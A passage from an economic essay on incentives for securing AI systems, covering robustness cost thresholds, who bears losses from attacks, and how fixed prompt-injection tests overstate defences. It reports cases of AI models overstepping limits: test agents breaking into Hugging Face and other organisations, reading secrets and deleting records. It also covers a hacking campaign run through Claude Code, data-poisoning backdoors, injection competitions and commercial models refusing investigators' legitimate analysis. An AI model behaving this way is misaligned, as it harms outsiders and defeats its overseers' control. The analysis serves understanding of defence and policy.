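- **cₙ** is the cost of an error on an ordinary input, and **cₐ** the cost of an error on an altered one.
- **D** is the extra cost of building the robust model, spread over all the predictions it will make.

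They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and their equations make the robust model as accurate on altered inputs as on ordinary ones. The expected cost of a prediction is then

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z) + D.

In the published equation that includes the training cost, a minus sign stands where the second line needs a plus in front of cₐp. With the sign corrected, the robust model is cheaper when

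p·cₐ(A − z) > cₙ(1 − p)z + D.

The left side is the attack damage that the robust model prevents. The right side is the cost of building the model and of its extra mistakes on ordinary inputs.

If both kinds of error cost the same and training is free, this reduces to pA > z. For a model that is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks on 1 per cent of its inputs, the robust version must be more than 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth having. Few robust models are that accurate, which is one reason Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one. They accept that equal costs are unrealistic. A bank can often recover a loan it granted by an honest mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money to a country that won't help get it back.

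If A = 0.95, p = 0.01, z = 0.03, cₙ = $1 and D = 0, the robust model pays when cₐ is more than 0.0297/0.0092, or about $3.23. If a successful attack costs $10 and the firm bears $2 of that, the firm keeps the ordinary model, because switching would cost it about $11,000 per million predictions. Outsiders would gain about $74,000 from the switch over the same million predictions. The firm in the Gordon–Loeb example bought some protection for everyone, but this one doesn't adopt the defence at all.

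Training costs can also change whether the robust model is worthwhile for society. According to Raff and colleagues, training a robust model takes from 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount of computing. If the extra training cost were $100,000 and the model made 10 million predictions before the firm replaced it, D would be one cent and the threshold would rise to $4.32. With only 1 million predictions, the threshold would be $14.10, and rejecting the robust model would be right for society as well as the firm. Robustness is therefore more likely to pay for a developer whose model serves millions of people than for a small deployer with its own model.

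An externality can also push a firm towards too much robustness. The example assumes that the firm bears the whole cost of ordinary errors. Suppose instead that each ordinary error costs the firm $1 and the customers it wrongly turns away $3, and that a successful attack costs $5, all borne by the firm. The firm adopts the robust model because $5 is still above its threshold of $3.23. But it is below society's threshold of $12.91, so the model's additional errors do more harm than the attacks would have done. A fraud filter that rejects honest customers might work like this, as long as those customers don't take their business elsewhere.

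### Cheaper protection around the model

Another reason Raff and colleagues give for their advice is that a firm can often reduce p without changing the model. It can make poisoning harder by attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which reveals any later tampering. To counter attacks on inputs, it can require a credit card or a key before anyone may query the system, add rules written by people, or retrain every quarter so that attacks soon become outdated. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand. This catches some attacks and gives the firm an upper estimate of p, which it needs to use their condition.

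Suppose such a measure cuts the share of altered inputs in the $10 example from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The threshold for a robust model rises from $3.23 to about $33, so a robust model is no longer worthwhile for society either. The firm saves roughly 1.8 cents per prediction and will adopt the measure if it costs less than that, while society would be willing to pay about 9 cents. The externality still exists, but it matters only if the measure's cost falls between those two figures, and a sign-up rule may well cost less than either. A firm's own losses can therefore be enough to make it adopt cheap measures that work, which is probably the best technical argument for trusting the market.

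It is harder to say how often robust models work. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight reported attacks and concluded that robust models help most in two situations: when attackers have already stolen the model or its data, and when the product ships to users who can take it apart. The antivirus program Cylance was in the second situation. Researchers learned from the product itself how to make malicious files look harmless, and robust methods were among the few workable remedies. In most of the other cases, Raff and colleagues thought ordinary precautions would have been enough.

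These are judgements, and one of them is out of date. The paper puts the probability of poisoning close to zero, partly because an attacker who had to alter a lot of data would find easier ways to do harm. The later finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model weakens that argument. Signatures don't help much here, because they reveal changes made after a firm has collected its data, and a developer that trains on web pages may collect data that is already poisoned.

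### Break-even points from real models

Robust models in practice do considerably worse on altered inputs than on ordinary ones. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, allow for this with measured figures, and they give the attacker a decision to make as well. Attacking pays if the success rate is higher than

(O + F)/(R + F),

where O is the cost of an attempt, F the penalty for a failed one and R the reward for success. If an attempt costs one cent, success brings $1 and failure goes unpunished, attacking pays at any success rate above 1 per cent. Samsinger and colleagues think that this is close to reality, so a rational attacker will alter every input within reach. An expected penalty of $1 for each failure would raise the required success rate to about 50 per cent. Law enforcement could thus protect many firms at once, but a single firm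 has little reason to pay for it.

For the defender, the result is a simple rule. Let r be the largest share of inputs that the attacker can alter, Δacc the accuracy that the robust model loses on ordinary inputs, and Δrob the accuracy it gains on altered ones. If both models cost the same to run, the firm should not defend when

r ≤ Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob).

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one well-known training method reduced ordinary accuracy from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent. The resulting robust model was worth using only if attackers altered more than about 17 per cent of the images. For another set of robust models, the threshold was about 10 per cent. With the first pair of accuracy figures, Raff and colleagues' condition gives a threshold of 8.3 per cent, roughly half of the 17 per cent, because it makes a generous assumption about robust models. Samsinger and colleagues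 suggest that the real share of altered inputs may be as low as 1 per cent.

The rule assumes that all errors are equally costly, and the externality returns when that assumption is dropped. If an error on an altered image costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the share of altered images at which the robust model becomes worthwhile falls from 17 per cent to about 2 per cent. A firm that bears only a fifth of that larger cost would not switch until the share reached about 9 per cent. Between 2 and 9 per cent, society would be better off with the robust model, but the firm would not choose it.

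Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) extended this approach in *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, again with attackers who weigh their costs. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum consider an attacker who practises on a substitute model before attacking the real one. Either model may be defended or undefended, and they ask whether openness about that choice conflicts with security. If it does, a firm protects itself by keeping quiet, which leaves buyers without information they would like to have about the product.

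### What defence costs now

The thresholds are only as reliable as the cost figures behind them, which vary enormously. Samsinger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that every defence proposed by then reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) reports an exception in a model of credit risk. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, training on attacked examples raised the model's score on ordinary data from about 0.735 to 0.743, and its score under attack only from 0.658 to 0.666. In that case the firm gives up no accuracy, so the reduction in losses from attacks only has to cover the cost of training.

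Malware detection shows the other extreme. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found that, in detectors that adapt as malicious software changes, stronger robust training reduced the detection of ordinary malware by 32 to 44 per cent. One of the milder defences tripled training time, but only from 0.24 hours to 0.71. A firm that looked only at its computing bill would miss almost all of the harm, which is the lost detection. Running costs matter more for the defence in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), which needs 1.76 times the computing of an undefended system. Earlier methods needed 4 to 22 times.

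Comparing such figures is risky because researchers measure a defence's drawbacks against different baselines. *TARE* (2026), an audit of papers on removing backdoors, identifies this problem in the accuracy losses they report. Many papers apply a defence to a poisoned model and record the drop in accuracy, but don't test the defence on a clean model. Most firms considering such a defence presumably hope their model is clean, but readers can't tell from these results how much of the drop comes from removing the backdoor and how much the defence would lower a clean model's accuracy.

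The same problem affects the best-documented fall in the cost of a defence. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, protects them against jailbreaks with classifiers, additional models that watch a conversation and block dangerous content. In January, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that these added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and 0.38 percentage points to the share of conversations refused. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave figures of 3.5 per cent for computing and 0.05 per cent for refusals. The two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable because their baselines differ.

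| | January 2025 | January 2026 | Comparable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 23.7% on top of the unguarded model | 3.5% of the cost of the previous classifiers | 100 to 3.5 |
| Refusals | 0.38-point rise in a sample of 5,000 conversations | 0.05% of live traffic | 0.073% to 0.050% |

The mismatch makes the reduction in computing look smaller than it was. The 3.5 per cent is a share of the computing used by the previous generation of classifiers, so the new ones use nearly 30 times less. If the previous generation still added about 23.7 per cent to the model's computing, the new ones add less than 1 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because the classifiers and the models they guarded had changed in the meantime. The saving comes mainly from a check that needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the guarded model has already made. It passes only about 5.5 per cent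 of traffic to a classifier that needs more.

For refusals, the mismatch exaggerates the improvement. The 0.38 points amount to about 19 conversations out of 5,000, so the estimate was imprecise, and it came from classifiers trained on a different set of rules. The previous generation refused 0.073 per cent of live traffic, so refusals fell by about a third, not seven-eighths. An intermediate design refused less than the final one, at 0.036 per cent, but needed eight times as much computing. The improvements didn't come from weaker protection, because testers found serious weaknesses less often in the final system than in any earlier one.

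Anthropic developed the first version under its own published safety policy, to stop people from getting help with weapons that would mostly hurt people outside the company. So a developer may pay for defences that mostly benefit outsiders, but one example can't show whether Anthropic or its competitors spend enough.

Cheaper defence helps outsiders even if firms count only their own losses. If each dollar of defence became ten times as effective, the earlier firm, with $2 million of its own and $6 million of other people's money at stake, would cut its spending from $216,000 to $90,000, yet the chance of a successful attack would fall from 15.8 to 5 per cent. The best spending for society would now be $190,000, and the net loss to society from the firm's underspending would shrink from $316,000 to $100,000. But the best level of risk for society would also fall, to 2.5 per cent, so outsiders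 would still face twice that level.

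## Who bears the loss when an attack succeeds?

The examples so far took the firm's share of the loss as given. In a real attack, that share depends on who suffers first and how much of the damage later comes back to the firm as refunds, contract claims, lost sales or bad publicity. It also depends on which firm we consider, because developers and deployers can each prevent some attacks that the other can't.

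### A bank's own money

Suppose a bank trains its own model to spot fraudulent loan applications, and a criminal learns to fill in the form so that the model approves it. If the bank lends $10,000, it loses about $10,000, and it will find out without anyone complaining. It can then retrain the model, hold unusual payments for a day, or have staff check a sample of approvals. The bank both bears the loss and has the means to act on it, as the market argument requires.

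If the criminal used a real person's name, a little of the loss still falls on that person, who may spend weeks clearing up a debt she never took on. If that time is worth $1,000, the bank bears ten elevenths of the total loss. On the curve from the Gordon–Loeb example, the bank would then leave the risk only about 5 per cent higher than it should be.

The incentive to make the model robust is weaker if the bank buys its filter from a developer. The bank still loses the $10,000, but only the developer can make the model itself more robust, and the developer loses nothing unless the contract makes it liable or the bank stops buying from it. Either could well happen, since a bank is a large customer that can measure its fraud losses.

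### A customer's data

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on a developer's language model. A stranger hides an instruction in a hotel review, and the assistant reads it and sends customers' passport details to the stranger. The customers are harmed first, and how much the travel company and the developer lose depends largely on how the customers react.

Suppose the leak affects 1,000 customers and costs each of them $200, or $200,000 in total. If 5 per cent of them leave, and the travel company would have made $300 in future profit from each, it loses $15,000, or 7.5 per cent of the harm. If the developer would have earned $20 from each departing customer's use of the assistant, it loses $1,000, or 0.5 per cent of the harm. I invented these figures, but some shrinking of the loss from customers to company to developer is hard to avoid, because each firm loses only its own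 profit from the customers who leave.

When customers move to a rival, the rival gains much of what the company loses, so the loss to society is small. The company still has as much reason to avoid losing those sales as to avoid a fine. This penalty can also be too large. If all 1,000 customers left, the company would lose $300,000 over an attack that caused $200,000 of harm, and it would have reason to spend too much on defence. The penalty equals the harm only if two thirds of the customers leave, and no mechanism makes that share likely.

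Contracts can shift some of the loss to the developer. The travel company could insist that the developer pay for leaks that a more robust model would have prevented, and the developer could insist that the company limit what the assistant may send. Both terms require someone to decide whose failure caused the leak. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that several firms may share responsibility for what an agent does. Sharing responsibility can weaken each firm's incentive to prevent losses. If two firms would each pay half of a $100,000 loss, neither will buy a $60,000 precaution on its own, although it would save them $40,000 together. The travel company and the developer already have a contract, so they could agree to split the cost. Customers have no part in that negotiation, and the firms will consider customers' losses only to the extent that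 they expect to pay for them.

### A stranger's network

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group manipulated the model into helping and targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

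In this case, Anthropic's customers attacked organisations that were not necessarily customers themselves. Anthropic lost the attackers' business when it banned their accounts. It also paid for the investigation and for better detection, including improved classifiers, and it notified affected organisations and the authorities. It does not list compensation among its measures. As far as is publicly known, the victims paid for their own repairs and bore the loss of whatever the spies took.

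In such a case, the attack affects the developer mainly through its reputation, which could suffer or improve. Some buyers will conclude that Claude is easy to misuse, and others that Anthropic catches misuse and admits to it. Buyers also worry mostly about attacks on themselves, so a company choosing a coding assistant has little selfish reason to prefer one that is harder to use in attacks on others.

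The gap between private and social incentives may be smaller than this suggests, because attackers who can't use one model may use another. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, but it thinks the campaign probably reflects how other leading models behave too. If so, a developer's extra defence prevents only the harm that attackers couldn't have done with a different tool. This makes extra defence less valuable to society when one developer acts alone, though not when all of them act together. Anthropic also argues that the abilities the attackers exploited are crucial for defenders, and its investigators relied on Claude to analyse the evidence. This is a good reason to keep offering the model, but it has little bearing on how hard the model should be to misuse.

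The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, makes the general case that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It adds that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which it calls a typical market failure. For example, victims of intimate imagery made without their consent bear psychological and social costs that the developer doesn't.

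The passage doesn't estimate how far firms fall short of the right level of security, and by Dourado's argument, an externality alone wouldn't prove that they fall short at all. But the harbour and bar in his examples serve the people who benefit. The person in a faked image, or a chemical company that spies have broken into, may have no dealings with the developer.

### Why one weakness can hurt many firms

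Losses also spread because firms share models. Bengio and colleagues observe that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can reach every application that depends on it. If a flaw cost each of a developer's 1,000 deployers $50,000, their combined loss would be $50 million. If each deployer paid the developer $10,000 a year, losing all of them for a year would cost the developer $10 million. The most a firm can lose in sales is what those sales were worth to it, however much damage its product does.

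Sharing a model also makes defence cheaper, since one improvement protects all 1,000 deployers. However, as in Tsoy's model, the developer may collect only part of the benefit. Repairs are harder after release. Bengio and colleagues note that such repairs disrupt the operations of firms using the model, which gives a deployer some reason to delay an update even when it is ready.

Poisoned public data can reach the models of several developers at once. In the 2025 experiment described earlier, about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker who puts such documents on public websites doesn't have to choose a target, because every developer that collects those pages also collects the documents. The attacker would still have to get enough of them past each developer's filters, which is a separate problem from making the backdoor work once they are in the training data.

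Individual developers may not want to pay to clean up public data. Suppose ten developers each expect to lose $1 million from a batch of poisoned pages, and finding the pages and getting them taken down would cost $3 million. The cleanup would save the developers $10 million in total, but one that paid for it alone would be $2 million worse off. The ten could perhaps agree to share the bill, but each could also wait for the others to pay, or filter its own copy of the data for less money, which would leave the poisoned pages online for everyone else.

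Some attacks also transfer, so an attack developed against one model works on another. Transfer rates vary widely, and the tests of commercial traffic-sign systems described earlier found no transfer between products. But Bengio and colleagues warn that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. When attacks transfer, a developer that leaves its model easy to probe lets attackers practise on it, and some of the resulting losses fall on the developer's competitors and their customers.

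### Break-ins during testing

In 2026, several developers discovered that models they were testing had entered other organisations' systems. These incidents were containment failures rather than adversarial attacks, since nobody had tried to make the models misbehave. But they show in unusual detail how a developer's security choices can cause losses for outsiders.

The best-documented victim is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had gained access to some of its internal datasets and credentials. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI (2026) then explained that it had been testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and that the models had broken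 into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. The models had also used accounts on four other services. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the intrusion reached 41 servers and four private code repositories.

Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and keep staff working around the clock. It also advised its users to change their access tokens, which passed a small part of the work on to people even further removed from OpenAI's test. Other companies' safeguards added to Hugging Face's work. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to run a freely downloadable model on its own machines.

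OpenAI bore some of the loss too. The agents read 956 secrets stored on its own systems, according to Axios, and OpenAI introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". The risk of such losses gave it good reason to contain the models better even if it ignored the harm to others, so the externality can't fully explain why it didn't. OpenAI may have misjudged what its models could do, although the warning signs weeks earlier make that a weaker excuse.

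After the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for developers and researchers working on security tools, according to Jacobs, in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. OpenAI had not publicly agreed at the time. His request resembles the bargaining that Coase described, except that it came after the damage and most of the benefit would go to third parties. In September, an advocacy group called LASST sued OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* quotes the group's accusation that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms" of its decisions. Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit, which OpenAI calls without merit, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

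Other victims didn't know they had been breached. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations through a test environment that should have had no internet access (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and added that in one of the first three cases the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

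A victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't complain, bargain or sue. If Anthropic hadn't disclosed the break-in, the victim would have borne the whole loss, and Anthropic's reputation would not have suffered. Developers may have no duty to disclose such incidents. LawAI, which studies AI law, found that three of the four categories in one reporting rule didn't cover the Hugging Face breach and that the fourth might not either.

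Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it mainly blamed the misconfigured test environment, which an outside partner had built. In September, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by discounting evidence that their targets were real and pursuing the task recklessly. Better containment or better training might therefore have protected the victims. Some victims could also have protected themselves, since the models got in partly through weak passwords and other basic security gaps. This fits Coase's point that the victim may be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost, but sealing one test environment would have protected all the victims at once.

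This kind of harm can occur without a profit motive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### Too little defence, or too much deployment?

Choi compares a firm that ignores other people's losses with an imaginary planner who counts everyone's gains and losses, to measure how much the firm overdeploys AI and underinvests in defending it. For each dollar a breach costs the firm, it costs outsiders e dollars. The planner therefore solves the same problem as the firm, but with the breach severity λ replaced by (1 + e)λ.

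Take a system with capability θ = 4, in a firm with readiness μ = 5 and severity λ = 1, and let e = 1.25. As before, the best breadth of deployment is α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), and the best security spending is d = α(√(λθ) − 1). For the firm, √(λθ) is 2, so

α = 10 − 4 = 6 and d = 6 × (2 − 1) = 6.

The planner uses a severity of 2.25, which makes the square root 3, so

α = 10 − 6 = 4 and d = 4 × (3 − 1) = 8.

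The planner deploys a third less AI and spends a third more on protecting it, so each unit of AI gets twice as much defence. The table also includes a regulator who can limit deployment but can't control security spending. All amounts are in the model's own units.

| Who decides | Deployment | Security spending | Chance of a breach | Firm's profit | Outsiders' expected loss | Profit minus outsiders' loss |
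|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 6 | 6 | 50% | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Planner | 4 | 8 | 33% | 14.7 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Regulator limiting deployment only | 3.5 | 3.5 | 50% | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.1 |

Under the planner, the firm's profit falls by about 3.3 and outsiders' losses fall by about 8.3. The regulator has to restrict deployment more than the planner would, because the firm still defends each unit as lightly as before.

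The size of the gap depends on e, for which Choi uses illustrative values ranging from 0.3 in retail to 1.5 in healthcare. With the healthcare figures, the firm deploys some AI and the planner deploys none. Choi sets λ for each industry using average breach costs, which don't show how much outsiders lose.

These results depend on the assumption that more capable systems get wider access, which Choi claims only for some firms. Suppose the firm in the example kept its system of capability 4 but gave it only the access that a system of capability 1 would get. The firm would then deploy 8 units and spend nothing on security, while the planner would deploy 7 and spend 3.5. The firm would still deploy too much and defend too little, but outsiders' expected loss would fall from 15 to 10, and the firm's profit would rise from 18 to 32.

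On these numbers, the firm would gain from restricting access if that cost less than 14, even if it ignored outsiders' losses. Yet Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary. The survey suggests that many firms pass up a precaution that would protect them as well as others, though it doesn't show that access grows with capability. Choi suggests several possible reasons: redesigning permissions is expensive, business units resist restrictions that slow their work, and managers find it hard to check how much authority they have given to systems that keep changing.

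## Can buyers tell a secure system from an insecure one, and do they check?

Managers who struggle to see how much authority their own AI systems have will find it even harder to judge the security of a model that another firm built. Market incentives depend on this judgment, because customers who bear a loss will pay to avoid it only if they can tell which product makes it less likely. If they can't, firms may supply too little security even when attacks harm only the buyer, without any of the externalities discussed in the previous section.

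### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its example is used cars, the bad ones being called "lemons" in American slang. Suppose the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer would value it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less to them will sell, so the average quality of the cars for sale is p/2. A buyer who understands this will pay at most 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. The same is true at every price up to 2, and no buyer would pay more than 2. No cars are sold, even though every sale could have left both sides better off.

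Software developers, unlike owners of used cars, choose the quality of what they sell. Akerlof also explains why developers might choose low quality. When buyers judge a product by the average for its market, most of the reward for a good product goes to sellers as a group rather than to the one who made it.

Suppose ten developers of equal size sell assistants that customers can't tell apart. Protecting an assistant would cost its developer $30 per customer per year and save each customer $50 in expected losses from prompt injection. If one developer does this, the average saving across the market rises by $5, so customers will pay $5 more for any of the ten assistants. That developer ends up $25 per customer worse off, while its nine rivals each gain $5 per customer. No developer has a reason to go first, even though the protection is worth $20 more per customer than it costs.

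Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) used Akerlof's argument to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. His later textbook chapter, *Economics*, gives the example of antivirus software in the 1990s, when people who couldn't tell a good package from a bad one bought the $10 product instead of the $20 one. The chapter adds that most of those who could inform buyers have reasons not to be honest with them. Security companies exaggerate threats, while banks and software companies play them down.

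In large organisations, the person who chooses a product may not be the one who suffers when it fails. Anderson observed in 2001 that managers often buy products they know to be second-rate from big-name suppliers, because that choice is least likely to get them fired.

### Guarantees, brands and certificates

Akerlof described several institutions that develop to deal with hidden quality, and he did not conclude that such markets must collapse. He noted that anyone who can identify good cars and guarantee them can make money. Defenders of the market can likewise argue that if buyers would pay to know which AI assistant is secure, someone can profit by telling them.

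A guarantee is the simplest of these institutions. It costs little for a seller who knows the product is good and a lot for one who knows it is bad, so buyers can treat the offer as evidence of quality. Security Boulevard's *Lemons and Liability* (2023) reports that Daniel Woods, a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh who also works for the cyber insurer Coalition, sees the software market as a market for lemons and thinks such markets give rise to warranties.

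A guarantee is good evidence of quality only if the seller knows how good the product is. Anderson and Moore, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), wrote that security can be worse than a lemons market because even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) rejects the lemons account because neither side knows enough to make a rational decision. A seller who doesn't know how secure its product is would be gambling by guaranteeing it, so a careful developer might refuse to offer a guarantee while a careless one readily does.

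Brands can also help, because a customer who is disappointed with a branded product can stop buying from the company, which gives it a reason to keep quality up. But the customer has to notice that something went wrong. A bank will notice when a fraudulent loan is never repaid, but someone whose AI assistant forwarded a document to a stranger may never find out, or may find out a year later and blame something else.

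Borrellas and Unceta propose certification as the remedy for dishonest suppliers, but Anderson's 2001 paper describes how it can go wrong. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for government computers, the government both carried out the evaluations and relied on the results. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays for the evaluation and picks the evaluator, so it can choose whoever asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and the scheme hadn't worked satisfactorily in any of them. He thought a certificate could even leave users worse off, because a court might be less willing to make a vendor disclose how a certified product works.

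Those failures came from poor incentives, and letting buyers choose the certifier could avoid them. The certifier would still need a reliable way to measure robustness.

### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

Testers usually measure a model's resistance to prompt injection by running a fixed list of attacks against it and reporting the share that succeed. According to *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, most published attack success rates still come from such lists. These tests take few resources to run and use the same attacks on every model, but they leave out what an attacker does after failing.

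Suppose a defence stops 99 of every 100 wordings of an attack. A test list that samples those wordings fairly will show an attack success rate of 1 per cent. An attacker who tries new wordings at random will need about 100 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then reuse it until somebody notices. If each attempt costs one cent, a reliable attack costs about a dollar. Real test lists may make a defence look even stronger than it is, because many of their attacks date from older models and the designers may have trained the defence against those attacks.

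*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much reported results can overstate a defence's security. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they target, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In one standard test, two of the defences let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones.

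The inventors had tested their defences and presumably believed the results. They were best placed to know how secure the defences were, and they were badly wrong. That looks more like Grigg's market, where neither buyers nor sellers know a product's quality, than Akerlof's, where sellers do.

The defences could still be useful despite the 90 per cent figure. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and explicitly did not study how hard each defence was to break. That difficulty matters economically because, in Ebel and Mitra's model, a defence deters an attacker if attacking costs more than it earns, even if a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. Google DeepMind (2025) took a similar approach when it trained its Gemini models to ignore injected instructions. It conceded that "no model is completely immune" and said it wanted to make attacks harder and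 costlier.

Smaller studies show the same pattern, with some complications. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well on a fixed test let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive attacks. But the fixed test used 420 cases, while the adaptive one used 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of the gap.

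*RAISED* (2026) illustrates the opposite risk. It reports a test of its own new defence with an adaptive attack tool, which never found a successful attack to build on. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because the tool may simply have been a weak attacker. A less scrupulous seller could have advertised the same result as proof of security, and few buyers would have known that it was not.

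### A public competition

Paying people is one way to get attackers who adapt. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported on a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the model took a harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in 3.2 per cent of attempts.

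Every model failed some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. How much safer that makes the Claude model depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of 37 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |
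| Share of 2,679 successful attacks, collected from all the models, that worked when repeated on this one | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini was 17 times as easy to attack by the first measure and less than three times as easy by the second. The first measure is the better guide for a buyer whose attackers will get only a few tries before someone stops them, but the second is closer to what the buyer will experience if attackers can keep trying unobserved.

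The ranking of the models is probably sound, because participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced a similar number of people, and the order stayed much the same throughout. The rates themselves are harder to generalize to real use. Participants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages few real attackers would have. But each attack had only one turn to succeed, and most models ran without the extended reasoning that may help them resist. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind.

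Attacks also carried over from one model to another, though very unevenly. The 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The percentages are rough because they rest on only 44 attacks, but the difference between the two directions is too large to be chance.

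A list of attacks that worked on the strongest model is a much harder test than a list made from attacks on a weak one, so buyers should ask which kind a developer passed. The finding is less welcome for the market, because a developer that hardens its own product doesn't necessarily make its competitors' products harder to attack. The previous section noted that attackers can practise on a poorly defended model, but here the best-defended model was the best one to practise on.

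### How long a good score lasts

Scores on any public test go out of date. Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models and plan to repeat the competition every quarter. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by the autumn, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Someone who read only that figure might conclude the developers had solved the problem.

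Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes as they search for a way in. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, it succeeded in 13 per cent of 100 scenarios within 150 queries and 34 per cent within its full budget of 320. When they ran the same attack using any of three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, it failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 queries. The defending model was the same, so the difference between 0 and 13 per cent came entirely from the attacker. A model's security rating therefore also depends on the attackers available when it was tested, and attackers improve whenever the models they use improve.

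The test was harsher than real use because the researchers switched off Google's protections outside the model and asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than dangerous ones. They also attacked an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, through Google's ordinary commercial service with the protections on. These attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 97 of 100 for the same model in the main test. The protections may not account for the whole improvement, because the commercial-service attacks also used another test's scenarios, a different attacking model and at most 25 queries. But a customer of that service gets the protected product, so the bare model's score would badly mislead her.

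### A low rate from unfinished work

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how an accident of method can make one model rank first. INFUSE is a benchmark, or standard test, that gives AI agents long computing tasks and hides malicious instructions in the files and other material they encounter. Attack success rates for 19 models, published in October, ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, so a buyer in a hurry would have picked it.

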